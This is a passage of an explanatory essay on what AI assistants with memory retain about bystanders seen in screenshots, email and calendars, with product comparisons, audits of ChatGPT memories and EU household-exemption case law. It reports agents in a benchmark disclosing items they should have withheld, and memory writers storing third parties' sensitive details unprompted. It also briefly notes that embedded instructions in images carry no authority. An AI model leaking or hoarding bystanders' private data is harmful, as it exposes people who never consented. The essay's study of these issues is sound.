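# What an AI assistant should remember about people it observes incidentally

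## How other people's data enters an assistant's memory

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks for a user. The first chat assistants could read only what the user typed. Current ones can also read documents, email, calendars and screenshots, and some can operate a computer by clicking and typing. Many also keep notes between sessions, so the user doesn't have to explain the same job, diet or project every time.

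Almost everything on a working person's screen also concerns someone else, such as the sender of an email, a colleague whose calendar sits next to the user's, or a relative in a notification. An assistant that reads the screen takes in these people's details, and one with memory can keep them for months. These people did not choose to deal with the assistant and usually do not know that it has seen their details. This raises the question of what it should store about them, what it should shorten and what it should forget.

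A *third party* is any person other than the user whose data the assistant handles. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, uses the similar term "non-user". *Incidental observation* is the assistant's exposure to personal data that it did not seek and that the user did not mean to give it. A *bystander* is a third party whom the assistant encounters only through incidental observation. As the review's title suggests, most assistants are designed for a single user, with one memory and one set of preferences. So a fact about a third party typically ends up among the user's own notes, where the third party can't see or delete it.

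### The team dinner

Maya wants to book a dinner for her team. She takes a screenshot of her screen, because her calendar shows which evenings are free, and asks her assistant to find a table. The screenshot also shows:

1. a message in which Tom mentions his peanut allergy;
2. an entry in Priya's calendar, "oncology follow-up";
3. a notification with Maya's sister's new phone number;
4. a message from a colleague, sent in confidence, that he will resign in March.

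Maya meant to show the assistant the free evenings. It also saw the four items because they were on the same screen. Tom's allergy is directly relevant to the choice of restaurant. Priya's appointment matters only as a blocked slot, and the phone number and the resignation do not matter at all.

In *CAPED*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that masks parts of a phone's screen before a remote model receives the image. They use "incidental" only for sensitive content that the task does not need. That definition would exclude Tom's allergy. The wider definition above includes it, which seems preferable here because people disagree about whether an assistant should keep useful facts it learned by accident.

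### From screenshot to later reuse

The first step is capture, which can happen sooner than the user expects. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, a screenshot taken in the ChatGPT Classic app can start uploading before the user sends the message. If Maya notices Priya's entry and removes the image, a copy may already have left Maya's computer.

An agent that operates a computer takes its own screenshots. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for letting its Claude models control a desktop, describes a loop in which the model requests an action and the developer's software performs it and returns the result. The loop repeats without user input until the task is complete. The screenshot command returns the full display, and a zoom command returns one region at full resolution, for text too small to read in the full screenshot.

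The whole image then enters the model's *context*, the text and images available to the model while it produces a reply. Unless something masks part of the image beforehand, the model receives the oncology appointment along with the free evenings. The assistant finds a restaurant that can cook without nuts and books a table for Thursday, which completes the task.

An assistant with memory may then perform a *memory write*, which saves something from the session to its *memory store*. The store consists of notes, summaries, snapshots or indexes that the assistant can use in later sessions. Maya might ask for the write ("remember that Tom can't eat peanuts"), or the system might do it unprompted. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, calls these two kinds user-initiated and agent-initiated. It also distinguishes visible memory, which the user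 can inspect, from internal memory, which may stay hidden.

An assistant often stores a *derived copy*, which is a summary, index entry, profile or other record made from an observed item. This copy can remain after the original is deleted. According to the help page for *ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI's web browser, OpenAI summarizes the pages visited by users who turn on browser memories. It deletes the page contents right afterwards and the summaries within seven days, but the memories drawn from those summaries remain.

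Derived copies can also change the meaning of their source. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT logs and memories, found that the system turned passing questions about symptoms into standing facts, such as a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The same process could apply to people other than the user. A memory writer could turn one calendar line into "Priya has cancer", even though the line could refer to a routine check years after her recovery.

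The last step is retrieval, and which stored items come back depends on the product. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on when models should forget, cites extracted system prompts (the hidden instructions that come before a conversation) as a sign that assistants usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation. With this design, the note about Priya would be in context when Maya asks, three months later, for help deciding who should lead a long project. Priya's health could affect the answer even if Maya didn't mention it.

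### Four places where data can remain

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that it is better to ask where a product stores information and under what policy it reuses it than whether a model "remembers" someone. He distinguishes memory in the model's weights, memory in the context, and external memory, which includes both logs and user profiles. For bystanders, it is useful to separate external memory into the notes an assistant can consult and the logs its provider keeps, because the two follow different rules.

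The **model weights** are numbers set during training that stay fixed during ordinary use, so Maya's assistant does not add her screenshot to its weights while it books the table. The screenshot could get there only if the provider later used it for training, which depends on the product and her settings. Du (2026) notes in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that facts in weights are hard to locate and delete, and gives this as a reason why most deployed agents keep their memory elsewhere.

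The **current context** holds the screenshot while the assistant works. Once the screenshot falls outside the context, the model cannot access it unless the software supplies it again.

The **memory store** is the saved data that the software draws on to give the assistant information. It includes past chats wherever the assistant can search them, so it can contain original pictures as well as notes about them. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operated a computer and has since been withdrawn, kept its screenshots in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page.

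The **provider's logs** are copies the company keeps for its own purposes, such as enforcing its usage rules. Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* states that the company deletes commercial customers' screenshots within 30 days by default.

Either the log or the memory store can hold data that the other lacks. A temporary chat in ChatGPT writes no memories, but OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* allows the company to retain a copy for up to 30 days. OpenAI's help page for Atlas warns that deleting every chat does not delete the browser memories. Logs can also be kept regardless of the user's settings. In 2025, during its dispute with The New York Times, OpenAI reported that a court order was forcing it to retain consumer chats.

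From here on, to *remember* an item means to keep it in the memory store in some form. To *forget* it means either never to write it there or to remove it later along with its derived copies. Forgetting leaves the logs untouched, which is a real limitation, but the store is where the assistant's own choices determine what is kept, and a detail kept there can resurface in front of Maya or someone she writes to.

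The assistant has three options for each detail it observes. It can **store** the detail unchanged, such as "Tom has a peanut allergy", for use at the next dinner. It can **summarize** by shortening or generalizing, so that Priya's entry becomes "Priya is busy on Wednesday afternoon", without the reason. Or it can **forget** the detail, for example by booking the table and recording nothing about the resignation. These examples illustrate the options and don't yet judge which is right in each case. Someone could reasonably object that Tom never agreed to a permanent health note in Maya's assistant, or that even Priya's blocked afternoon has no use once the dinner is over.

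### The memory writer and the attached material

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give a compact formal picture of how a store grows:

*M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)*, where *U = (q, d)*

*M* is the memory store before the session and *M′* the store after it. *U* is the user's input, which has two parts: the request *q*, and any material *d* that the user attaches or links. *W* is the memory writer, the mechanism that picks out what to save. In words, the new memory is the old memory plus whatever the writer produces from the request and the attachment, given what the store already contains. In a later session, with a new input *U′*, the reply is

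*y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))*

where *R* retrieves items from the store and *G* is the language model that generates the answer.

In Maya's case, the request *q* is a single sentence about a table for the team and names nobody. The attached screenshot *d* contains details about Tom, Priya, her sister and the colleague who is leaving. In general, information about bystanders enters through the attachment. A user writes the request for the assistant and can leave things out, but other people wrote much of the attached material for other readers, with no assistant in mind.

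The writer also takes *M* as an input. If the store already records that Priya reports to Maya and leads a certain project, the writer can attach the oncology entry to an identified person with a job and a manager. The same entry would reveal much less in an empty store.

*W* comes in two forms. In some assistants, the language model calls a memory tool during the conversation. In others, a separate memory manager observes the exchange and decides what to save, sometimes only after it ends. A separate manager may save information about Priya whether or not the assistant's reply mentions her.

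The formula's union sign implies that the store only grows, whereas Du points out that in a well-designed system the update also summarizes, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. Merging can help a bystander by dropping a detail, but it can also make things worse, because once Tom's allergy has become part of "the team prefers nut-free restaurants", a search for his name will no longer find it. The formula also defines *d* as something the user supplied. An agent that operates a computer gathers material itself, so *d* has to include everything its tools return. Du's version of the update does this by counting tool results among the agent's inputs.

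### Three routes into the store

Sometimes the user *talks about* someone, as when Maya types that Tom is allergic to peanuts. She has chosen the fact, put it in her own words and given some hint of why it matters. Tom had no say, but the assistant can use Maya's decision to mention it as a guide.

Sometimes the user *hands over a document* about someone, such as a forwarded email thread or a CV. Maya chose to share the document, but probably not every line in it. If she forwards an email in which Priya tells her to "remember that I'm in treatment on Wednesdays", a memory system might treat Priya's words as an instruction to save. Jarin and colleagues built one of their tests around pasted text with cues of this kind.

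Sometimes the agent *happens to see* information about someone while doing something else. For example, it opens the calendar to look for a free evening and sees Priya's appointment. Similarly, an assistant meant for one person can pick up whoever is nearby through its camera or microphone.

The boundaries between these routes are not sharp. Maya's screenshot is formally a document because she attached it, but she selected none of the four items. Researchers have not studied these distinctions much. Chen and colleagues put all three routes, apart from cameras and microphones, into a single category for people who become involved through information about them. Only 8 of the 123 cases of involvement they coded fall into that category.

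Chance sightings are the hardest of these to handle, mainly because nobody has selected the data. When Maya mentions Tom's allergy, the assistant has reason to think it is relevant and perhaps that she wants it kept, but an agent that scrolls past Priya's appointment has no such evidence. Maya may not know that the agent saw the appointment, in which case she cannot correct what it does with the information, and Priya is even less likely to know. Chance sightings also involve much more data, since an agent can capture the full screen many times during one task.

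A fixed list of sensitive topics would not be enough to separate necessary information from incidental information because, as Shen and colleagues observe, the same content can be necessary in one task and incidental in another. For example, a photo is necessary when the user asks the assistant to send it, but incidental when it appears beside the one she wants. If Maya had asked the assistant to arrange cover for Priya's medical appointments, it would have needed the oncology entry.

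There is some evidence that current agents often fail to separate what they should share from what they should withhold. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents everyday tasks in which appropriate and inappropriate items were available together. In one, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal purchases. On average, the agents disclosed something they should have withheld in 67.9% of scenarios. That figure overstates the everyday risk because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which other models had already failed, and they interpret it as a way to compare agents. Their comparison of ways to access the applications suggests that the failures seem to come from the mixture of content rather than from difficulty reading pixels.

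The study measured what agents sent to other people, but not what they wrote into memory. Deciding what to store is arguably harder, because the system writes a memory note before anyone knows which task will use it or who will read the answer. An agent messaging a colleague knows the recipient, and can at least check whether an item belongs in a message to that person.

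## What assistants now store about people other than the user

When OpenAI launched memory for ChatGPT in April 2024, the feature relied on strong cues from the user, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". It probably would not have saved Priya's appointment, because Maya had no reason to ask for a note about it. Since then, the large assistants have moved toward choosing what to remember automatically, and they now draw on email, calendars and the user's screen as well as chats.

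### What triggers a memory write

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two kinds of memory. *Saved memories* are separate notes that the user asks for or that ChatGPT adds because they seem useful. *Reference chat history* lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations that the user didn't ask it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes the process behind the newer kind of memory. Software reads many conversations in the background, writes a summary of what matters to the user, and keeps revising it. For example, the summary lists a trip to Singapore as planned, then as past once the date has gone by.

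Revision could help a bystander, since the system might drop an outdated note that Priya is in treatment. But a system that draws on many conversations can also combine details that Maya never connected, such as Priya's Wednesday absences and a calendar entry from another month. OpenAI judges the system on whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. None of these criteria rewards leaving out a detail about someone else.

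ChatGPT's memory can also draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users on every plan have been able to connect iCloud Mail and Calendar since October 27, 2026. If Priya shares her calendar with Maya, a connection like this could expose the oncology entry without a screenshot. The same release notes introduce *dots*, agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. A dot's memory carries over between the app and text messages.

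Claude's memory works in a similar way. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a set of topics that Claude writes during a conversation, either on request or unprompted. Cowork, where users hand over whole tasks, shares this memory when it runs in the cloud, and what comes up during a task carries back into chat. Something an agent happened to see could therefore plausibly turn up in a later conversation. Cowork sessions on the user's own computer do not use memory.

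Gemini's saved info is closer to the original notepad. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes how users add entries, either by typing them into the settings or by asking Gemini to save them during a chat. Users can also ask Gemini to consult past chats. A bystander's details would therefore be in the saved entries only if Maya put them there, though Gemini could still retrieve them from an old conversation.

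Two other products save what is on the screen. Recall, a Windows 11 feature for Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs, takes periodic snapshots so that the user can later search for anything that appeared there. It stores every snapshot as a memory, whether or not the contents are useful, and each one includes the whole screen unless a filter applies.

Chronicle does something similar for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* explains, background agents periodically capture the display and send the images to OpenAI's servers, which turn them into text summaries. Codex saves the summaries on the user's computer and loads them into its context later. The summaries can cover the user's conversations as well as the documents they were reading, so the captures include other people's messages.

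The nearest equivalent for sound is ChatGPT's Meetings plugin. It takes notes on what people say in a meeting and saves a summary with action items, which the user can keep private or share. The notes draw on everyone who speaks, including people who don't use ChatGPT. Wearable microphones raise the same problem in places where people have even less reason to expect a note-taker.

| Feature | On by default? | What triggers a write | What happens to pictures or sound |
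|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | OpenAI's help page gives no default for personal accounts | A request, or automatic selection | Chats, with their images, stay until the user deletes them |
| Claude memory | On for Free, Pro and Max plans; off for Team and Enterprise | A request, or automatic selection during the chat | The memory consists of written topics |
| Gemini saved info | Empty until the user adds something | A request, or an entry in the settings | Deleting a live chat's activity also deletes its screenshares |
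| Recall | Off | Periodic capture of the screen | Snapshots stay on the device for a period the user can set |
| Chronicle | Off | Periodic capture of the screen | Recordings last six hours; text summaries remain |
| Meetings plugin | Optional add-on | Speech in a meeting | Audio lasts until the notes are ready |

The defaults matter because many users never change them. Claude's memory reached all users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University, and is on by default on personal plans. Recall and Chronicle, which capture far more, are off by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now watches your screen to remember what you're working on* reports that OpenAI launched Chronicle as a preview for Pro subscribers on macOS, but not in the EU, the UK or Switzerland. OpenAI also excluded the same places when it first gave dots to Pro users. OpenAI gives no reason in its release notes, but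 stricter European privacy law is the obvious explanation.

In every case, the user is the one who opts in. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* promises that each user of a shared computer chooses separately whether to opt in and cannot see the others' snapshots. Tom and Priya have no account on Maya's laptop, so this promise does not cover them.

### How long the pictures last

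According to Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space*, the user can limit how long Recall keeps snapshots to 30, 60, 90 or 180 days, or set no time limit. If the user sets no limit, Windows deletes the oldest snapshots only when they fill the disk space allotted to them, which by default is 25 GB on a 256 GB machine and 150 GB on a machine with a terabyte or more. Some test builds of Windows 11 instead give new machines a default limit of 90 days.

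Chronicle's recordings disappear after six hours, according to OpenAI, and the Meetings plugin deletes its audio once the notes are ready. In both cases, the summary or notes made from the recording remain. Deleting recordings quickly limits what a thief or a court could obtain later, but it protects Priya much less if the summary already mentions her appointment.

Neither design is clearly better for a bystander. Recall processes and encrypts everything on the device, and Microsoft cannot view the snapshots, so Priya's entry never leaves Maya's laptop. But it stays there exactly as it appeared. Chronicle sends the picture to a company's servers and soon deletes it, and the summary that remains might leave Priya out. A good summary would be better for her than a snapshot, but one that overstated the entry could be worse.

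Google saves Gemini chats through a setting called Keep Activity, which is on by default for adults. When the setting is off, Google still keeps conversations for up to 72 hours to provide the service and process feedback.

### What the user can see and delete

Suppose Maya finds out that her assistant has a note about Priya and wants to remove it. In Claude's settings, she can open a list of topics, which Anthropic describes as everything Claude remembers, and edit or delete the relevant one. Deleting the original chat does not delete the memory entries it produced. In this respect the feature is worse for bystanders than its older version, which some Enterprise customers still have and which removes deleted conversations from memory.

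Maya has to do more in ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that the high-level memory summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, so Maya could find nothing about Priya there even though ChatGPT still has information about her. Maya can also ask ChatGPT directly or check the sources that sometimes appear under a reply, though these may not show every factor either. To remove the information completely, she has to delete it from the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, and any files, and deal with any connected app that contains it. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted saved memory for up to 30 days.

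Users can also choose "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references but leaves the source in place. In the *Dreaming* announcement, OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of a preference that memory should respect. This gives the user some peace, as intended, but does little for Stan, since the system presumably has to keep something about him to know whom to avoid.

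Recall lets the user delete a single snapshot, a recent stretch of time, or everything from one app or website. Microsoft doesn't describe a way to delete everything about one person. Maya could search for Priya's name and delete the results one at a time, but that only works if she remembers that Priya was on the screen.

Priya can't do any of this herself. If she learned about a note, she would have to ask Maya to remove it or go to the company.

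### What the makers write about other people

The help pages for ChatGPT memory and Gemini's saved info have no rule for details about third parties. OpenAI comes close to one for health information. Its improved memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated Enterprise workspaces, and OpenAI tells these customers not to enter protected health information while using it. That information is mostly about patients, who are third parties when the user is a clinician. The restriction applies only where OpenAI has contracts under American health-privacy law. A manager who uses a personal account to paste in a colleague's diagnosis gets only a general warning that sensitive information can appear in memory.

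Anthropic says more openly that memory includes other people. Its list of what Claude remembers includes "the people and places in your work and life". The equivalent list for the older version named only work-related context and did not mention people. In one example, a user asks Cowork to draft an update for a manager, and Claude already knows who the manager is and how that manager likes updates written. Few managers would object, but this is still a profile entry about someone who never used the app. The example also shows why a rule against storing anything about third parties would make an assistant much less useful.

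Claude also has the clearest published limits. By default it does not store sensitive topics "like your health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics". It also does not store government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks. Anthropic words the first limit around the user, so it is unclear whether Priya's appointment falls under it. A sensible implementation would treat any health detail as sensitive, whoever it is about. Even then, the user can allow Claude to store sensitive topics, and that one setting appears to cover everyone. Maya might turn it on so that Claude remembers her migraines, and thereby remove any protection Priya had.

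Recall's filter is on by default, and Microsoft gives passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers as examples of what it is designed to catch. None of the four items in Maya's screenshot is like these, so Windows would probably save Priya's entry. But the filter works on whole snapshots, so if a card number were visible beside the entry, Windows would save neither.

Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* explains that Recall uses no facial recognition but can still link a picture to an individual through context, such as a famous athlete's jersey and number. Recall can also return results about the emotions people in an image seem to show, and it makes the text in each snapshot searchable. A search for Priya could therefore bring up her messages and calendar entries, and perhaps photographs of her if a name or another clue appears nearby.

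### Rules for the models and terms for the users

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general rules for how their models should behave. These could fill the gap, since a model often writes the memories.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which has since been revised, sets out how the company intends its models to behave. It includes a commitment to safeguard "individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI", which fits users better than bystanders, who don't interact with the AI. The privacy rule covers requests for information about people and tells the model not to supply private or sensitive details about them. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells the model to assume that users are allowed to share the material they provide.

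The two instructions are compatible in ordinary cases. If a stranger asks for Priya's medical history, the assistant should refuse. If Maya pastes in an email from Priya and wants help with a reply, the assistant should help without demanding proof of Priya's consent. But neither instruction settles whether the assistant should keep the email for other tasks, even if Maya may share it for this one. If Maya asks three months later what was wrong with Priya, it is unclear whether she is requesting private information about someone else or asking for her own material back.

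The Model Spec also affects bystanders, perhaps more than OpenAI intended, by ranking instructions by authority: OpenAI's own rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Quoted text, images and tool results have no authority by default. This protects the user from commands hidden in a web page, and it should also stop an assistant from treating Priya's "remember that I'm in treatment on Wednesdays" as an order to save a note. But the resigning colleague's request for confidentiality has no authority as an instruction either, because it arrives in a screenshot. The model can still use its judgment to treat the request as evidence of what the colleague expects, but it may not do so.

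Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the values it wants Claude to have, leaves more to judgment. Anthropic distinguishes *principals*, the people whose instructions Claude acts on, from everyone else, and asks Claude to still care about the interests and well-being of people who aren't principals. It also lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh. Priya's case fits more naturally into this scheme than into a rule about requests. But the constitution sets no retention rule, so reasonable readers could disagree about whether Tom's allergy should stay in memory.

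OpenAI added a section on dots and other agentic features to its terms on September 30, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such documents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) lets users decide what access to give these agents and holds users responsible for the actions the agents take and the content they share. It also requires users to provide oversight that suits the task. The section has no provision on what an agent remembers about third parties.

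An older clause on images is more protective. It forbids users to identify a person using the model's visual abilities, or to "solicit or infer private or sensitive information about a person". Maya would arguably break it if she uploaded Priya's calendar and asked what illness Priya had, but she actually asked for a restaurant. If the memory writer then infers unprompted that Priya has cancer, nobody has solicited that information. The clause binds users, so it applies poorly to an inference made by the provider's own software.

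### What two audits found in ChatGPT's memories

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analyzed 12,112 memories from 766 people who had donated their ChatGPT data. About 1,200 people had donated data, but the rest had no stored memories. GPT-5 labeled each memory on nine dimensions, including whether it contained identifying information about real people other than the user.

It found such information in 703 ChatGPT memories, or 5.8% of the total. These belonged to 205 users, more than a quarter of those with any memories. The details included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, coworkers' opinions of the user, the behavior of former partners, and doctors' recommendations.

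Only 0.6% of the memories showed any sign that the user had asked for them. This figure covers all memories, not just the 703, but it makes it unlikely that users deliberately requested many of the notes about third parties. Garimella also found that about 65% of memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Another 84 memories, from 46 users, were classed as highly sensitive, a group that included mental-health crises, addiction and domestic violence. Such problems often involve a partner or relative, but the audit does not report how much the highly sensitive memories overlap with those about third parties.

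Short notes can also identify people when combined. In Garimella's illustration, three separate memories record that the user is in Berlin, works as a senior data engineer at SAP, and has a wife, Maria, who is pregnant with their second child. Together they would probably be enough to find both the user and Maria online, and the sensitive fact, the pregnancy, is about Maria. Among the 577 users with at least three memories, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk. Those ratings don't cover the risk to the people around the users.

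Garimella built the audit in a few hours with AI coding tools, spent less than $10 on model calls, and warns that the results may not be fully correct. Because the label is rare, even a low error rate could distort the count. If GPT-5 wrongly flagged only 2% of the memories that named nobody else, those errors would account for about a third of the 703. GPT-5 could also have missed people whom a note describes without naming. The finding that a sizeable minority of users have notes about other people is much more reliable than the exact percentage.

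Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller sample in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mainly from Europe and the United States, who obtained their data through their legal right of access and donated it. The researchers traced each memory to the message that triggered it, which gave them 2,050 memories from 65 of the participants across 1,058 conversations. About one message in eleven in those conversations led to a memory.

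Dash and colleagues then searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages contained one, so ChatGPT wrote 96% of the memories without a detected request. The search can miss requests worded differently, so 96% may be slightly too high. Garimella's estimate of 99.4% is less reliable because it depends on signs of a request in the memory itself, where requests often leave no trace. Both estimates indicate that users rarely ask ChatGPT to save a memory.

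GPT-4o labeled 28% of these memories as personal data under European law and 7% as special-category data, which is more strictly protected and includes health and religion. At least one special-category memory was stored for 54% of the participants. To check the labels, two of the researchers annotated 100 memories by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, and the model's labels matched theirs 74% of the time on average. This agreement is high enough to show that sensitive data is common in these stores, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

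Dash and colleagues did not count third parties separately. They treat memory as a portrait of the user, so a name in their data could be the user's or someone else's. By their account, OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user explicitly asked. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about bystanders, but if ChatGPT often kept users' own health details despite that policy, there is little reason to expect it to be more careful with Priya's, for which OpenAI had published no specific rule.

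### From chats to screens

Both audits cover the list of saved memories, which OpenAI now calls the legacy version. The newer background process draws on more material, and its summary may be incomplete. An auditor who repeated the count today could miss part of what the system can use, so finding fewer third parties would not be good evidence that the system retained less about other people.

The audits also draw on ChatGPT conversations, and neither separately measures what an agent stores from a screen. The people in Garimella's 703 memories are mostly those users talk about, such as children, spouses, doctors and former partners. A screen also shows many people the user would never mention, such as everyone copied on an email. That suggests a higher share of notes would be about third parties than in chats, but the share could be lower if the memory writer concentrates on the user's task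 and ignores most of these people. The 5.8% figure doesn't show which is true.

Chronicle would be good to study because it saves its summaries as readable text files on the user's own computer. Volunteers could donate these files, much as they donated their ChatGPT data, and researchers could count the people who appear in them. To count the people Chronicle recorded but left out of its summaries, researchers would also need to obtain the recordings within six hours, before OpenAI deletes them.

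## The case for letting the user decide

One view is that the user should decide whether other people belong in an assistant's memory, because the memory is the user's own notebook. People remember things about each other, write diaries and fill address books without asking permission. If Maya can write "Tom: no peanuts" on a card in her kitchen drawer, it is hard to see why she should need Tom's agreement to keep the same words in her assistant.

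### The notebook argument

An assistant that forgets a spouse's allergy or a client's name is worse at its job. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who tells an AI agent to forget their peanut allergy, asks it to order lunch months later, and ends up in hospital after it orders a spring roll with peanut sauce. The argument seems stronger when the allergy is someone else's, because Maya is unlikely to forget her own allergy but could easily forget Tom's, and he would be the one harmed.

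Some philosophers go further and treat a notebook as part of its owner's mind. *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, 2024) retells the standard example, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced in 1998. Otto has mild dementia and writes down what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook. He relies on the notebook, always has it at hand and trusts what he has written in it without checking. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it should count as part of his mind.

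If that is right, tampering with the notebook could be as serious as tampering with Otto himself. Chatterjee argues in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds* that the law should protect objects that a person's thinking depends on, much as it protects the clothes and glasses on a person's body. On this view, forcing Maya's assistant to delete a fact about Priya would be like forcing Maya to forget it, which nobody thinks Priya is entitled to demand.

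The extended mind also has a drawback for the user. Clowes and colleagues describe a recruiter who relies so heavily on an AI system that it counts as part of her mind. If the system discriminates between candidates, she seems to be responsible, since we hold people responsible for what their own minds decide. By the same reasoning, Maya couldn't blame the software if a note about Priya's illness led her to give a project to someone else.

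Outside philosophy, calls for user control are mostly about the user's relationship with technology companies. The venture capital firm USV wants many small products that show the value of "user-owned memory", and OpenAI describes its assistant as a tool that should maximize users' autonomy. The notebook argument goes further by extending this control to facts about other people, and European law partly accepts that extension.

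### The household exemption

Article 2(2)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, exempts individuals who handle personal data in the course of "a purely personal or household activity". If the exemption covers Maya's notes, the GDPR doesn't require her to tell Tom about them, justify keeping them or give him a copy.

The GDPR exempts personal or household activities. According to gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, one of the explanatory passages that come before the law's articles, household activities could include letters, address lists and social networking. The mention of social networking was new. Van Alsenoy (2016) notes in *I tweet therefore I am subject to data protection law* that the exemption kept the wording of the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, though the new recital may have widened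 it slightly. He regrets that lawmakers did not do more to clarify the exemption's scope.

Recital 18 also rules out any connection to a professional or commercial activity, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission applies the same limit in *What is the household exemption*. This is a problem for Maya, because she is booking a dinner for her team. Her sister's phone number is a family matter, but the details about Tom, Priya and the departing colleague came to her through work, and she would probably use them there. A large share of what assistants see is work of this kind, so the exemption covers much less of their memory than the comparison with a diary suggests.

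### Lindqvist: a private note and a public page

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first limited the exemption in *Bodil Lindqvist* (2003), a case with facts much like those of Maya's screenshot. Lindqvist, the defendant, taught confirmation classes in a Swedish parish. In 1998, after taking a computing course, she made a website for parishioners. It described 18 of her colleagues, including their jobs and hobbies, and in many cases their family circumstances and phone numbers. She wrote that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds.

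Lindqvist hadn't asked her colleagues, and she took the pages down when she learned that some of them objected. A Swedish court still fined her 4,000 kronor. On appeal, the case went to the CJEU, which held that the exemption covers only activities within private or family life, and not publishing data online, where an indefinite number of people can read it. The judges also read "data concerning health" broadly enough to include the foot injury.

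The ruling leaves room for a private memory store, since the problem was publication. The same details in Lindqvist's own address book would have raised no issue. But an assistant can publish a private note by using it in a post. Van Mil and Quintais (2022), in *A Matter of (Joint) control*, also point out that the case law doesn't explain what counts as an indefinite number of readers, so a memory that a whole department can search might or might not count as published. If a sore foot is health data, so are a peanut allergy and an oncology appointment.

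### Ryneš: where the camera points

The second case, the CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), concerned recordings that only their owner could access. Unknown people had attacked Ryneš and his family in the Czech Republic for several years and repeatedly broken the windows of their house. In October 2007 he started using a fixed camera under the eaves, which covered his own entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. It recorded no sound and saved the pictures to a hard disk, overwriting the oldest when the disk was full.

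Within two days, someone shot out a window with a catapult. The footage identified two suspects, and the police used it in the criminal case. One suspect then asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had broken the law by recording passers-by without their consent, not informing them and not registering the system.

The CJEU agreed that the exemption did not apply. It emphasized the word "purely" and held that a camera covering even part of a public space points outward from the owner's private setting. Ryneš's good reasons for filming and careful storage of the footage did not change this.

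In the same judgment, the CJEU confirmed that letters and address books stay exempt even if they "incidentally" concern other people's private lives. An assistant that reads Maya's personal email is more like someone reading letters, while a wearable microphone that records strangers on a train is much closer to Ryneš's camera. Van Mil and Quintais similarly think the exemption arguably covers a Google Assistant owner whose speaker at home picks up a room-mate's request, but probably not one whose phone collects bystanders' data while she runs errands.

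A work calendar on a laptop is harder to classify, because it is neither a public space nor a private letter. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the EU's joint body of privacy regulators, offers some help. As van Mil and Quintais summarize it, the assessment should consider the relationship between the two people, the scale and frequency of the processing, and the harm it could do. These criteria favor a single note about a friend and weigh against a system that captures the screen all day and keeps health details about colleagues.

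### Evidence of abuse

Ryneš lost on the exemption, but his case still illustrates one of the better arguments for letting users keep records. People who face harassment often need dates, messages and names, and the harasser will not agree to be recorded. Requiring consent would therefore let the harasser prevent the record. Limiting memory to the current task could also fail, because the first hostile message may seem irrelevant to what the user was doing until later messages reveal a pattern.

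The need for evidence can justify keeping particular records even where the household exemption doesn't apply. The CJEU has said that courts and regulators can weigh an owner's legitimate interest in protecting his family, property and health. The 1995 directive also allowed the use of sensitive data where a legal claim required it, and the GDPR keeps that exception.

The need to document harassment is a weaker argument for automatic memory than for memory the user controls. A note that "the user feels harassed by a colleague" is the assistant's paraphrase, and a lawyer would much rather have the original messages with their dates. The user would do better to save those deliberately. But a controlling former partner could also ask an assistant to log someone's movements and describe this as collecting evidence. An assistant that defers entirely to its user can't reliably tell this request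 from a victim's.

### Three weaknesses in the comparison

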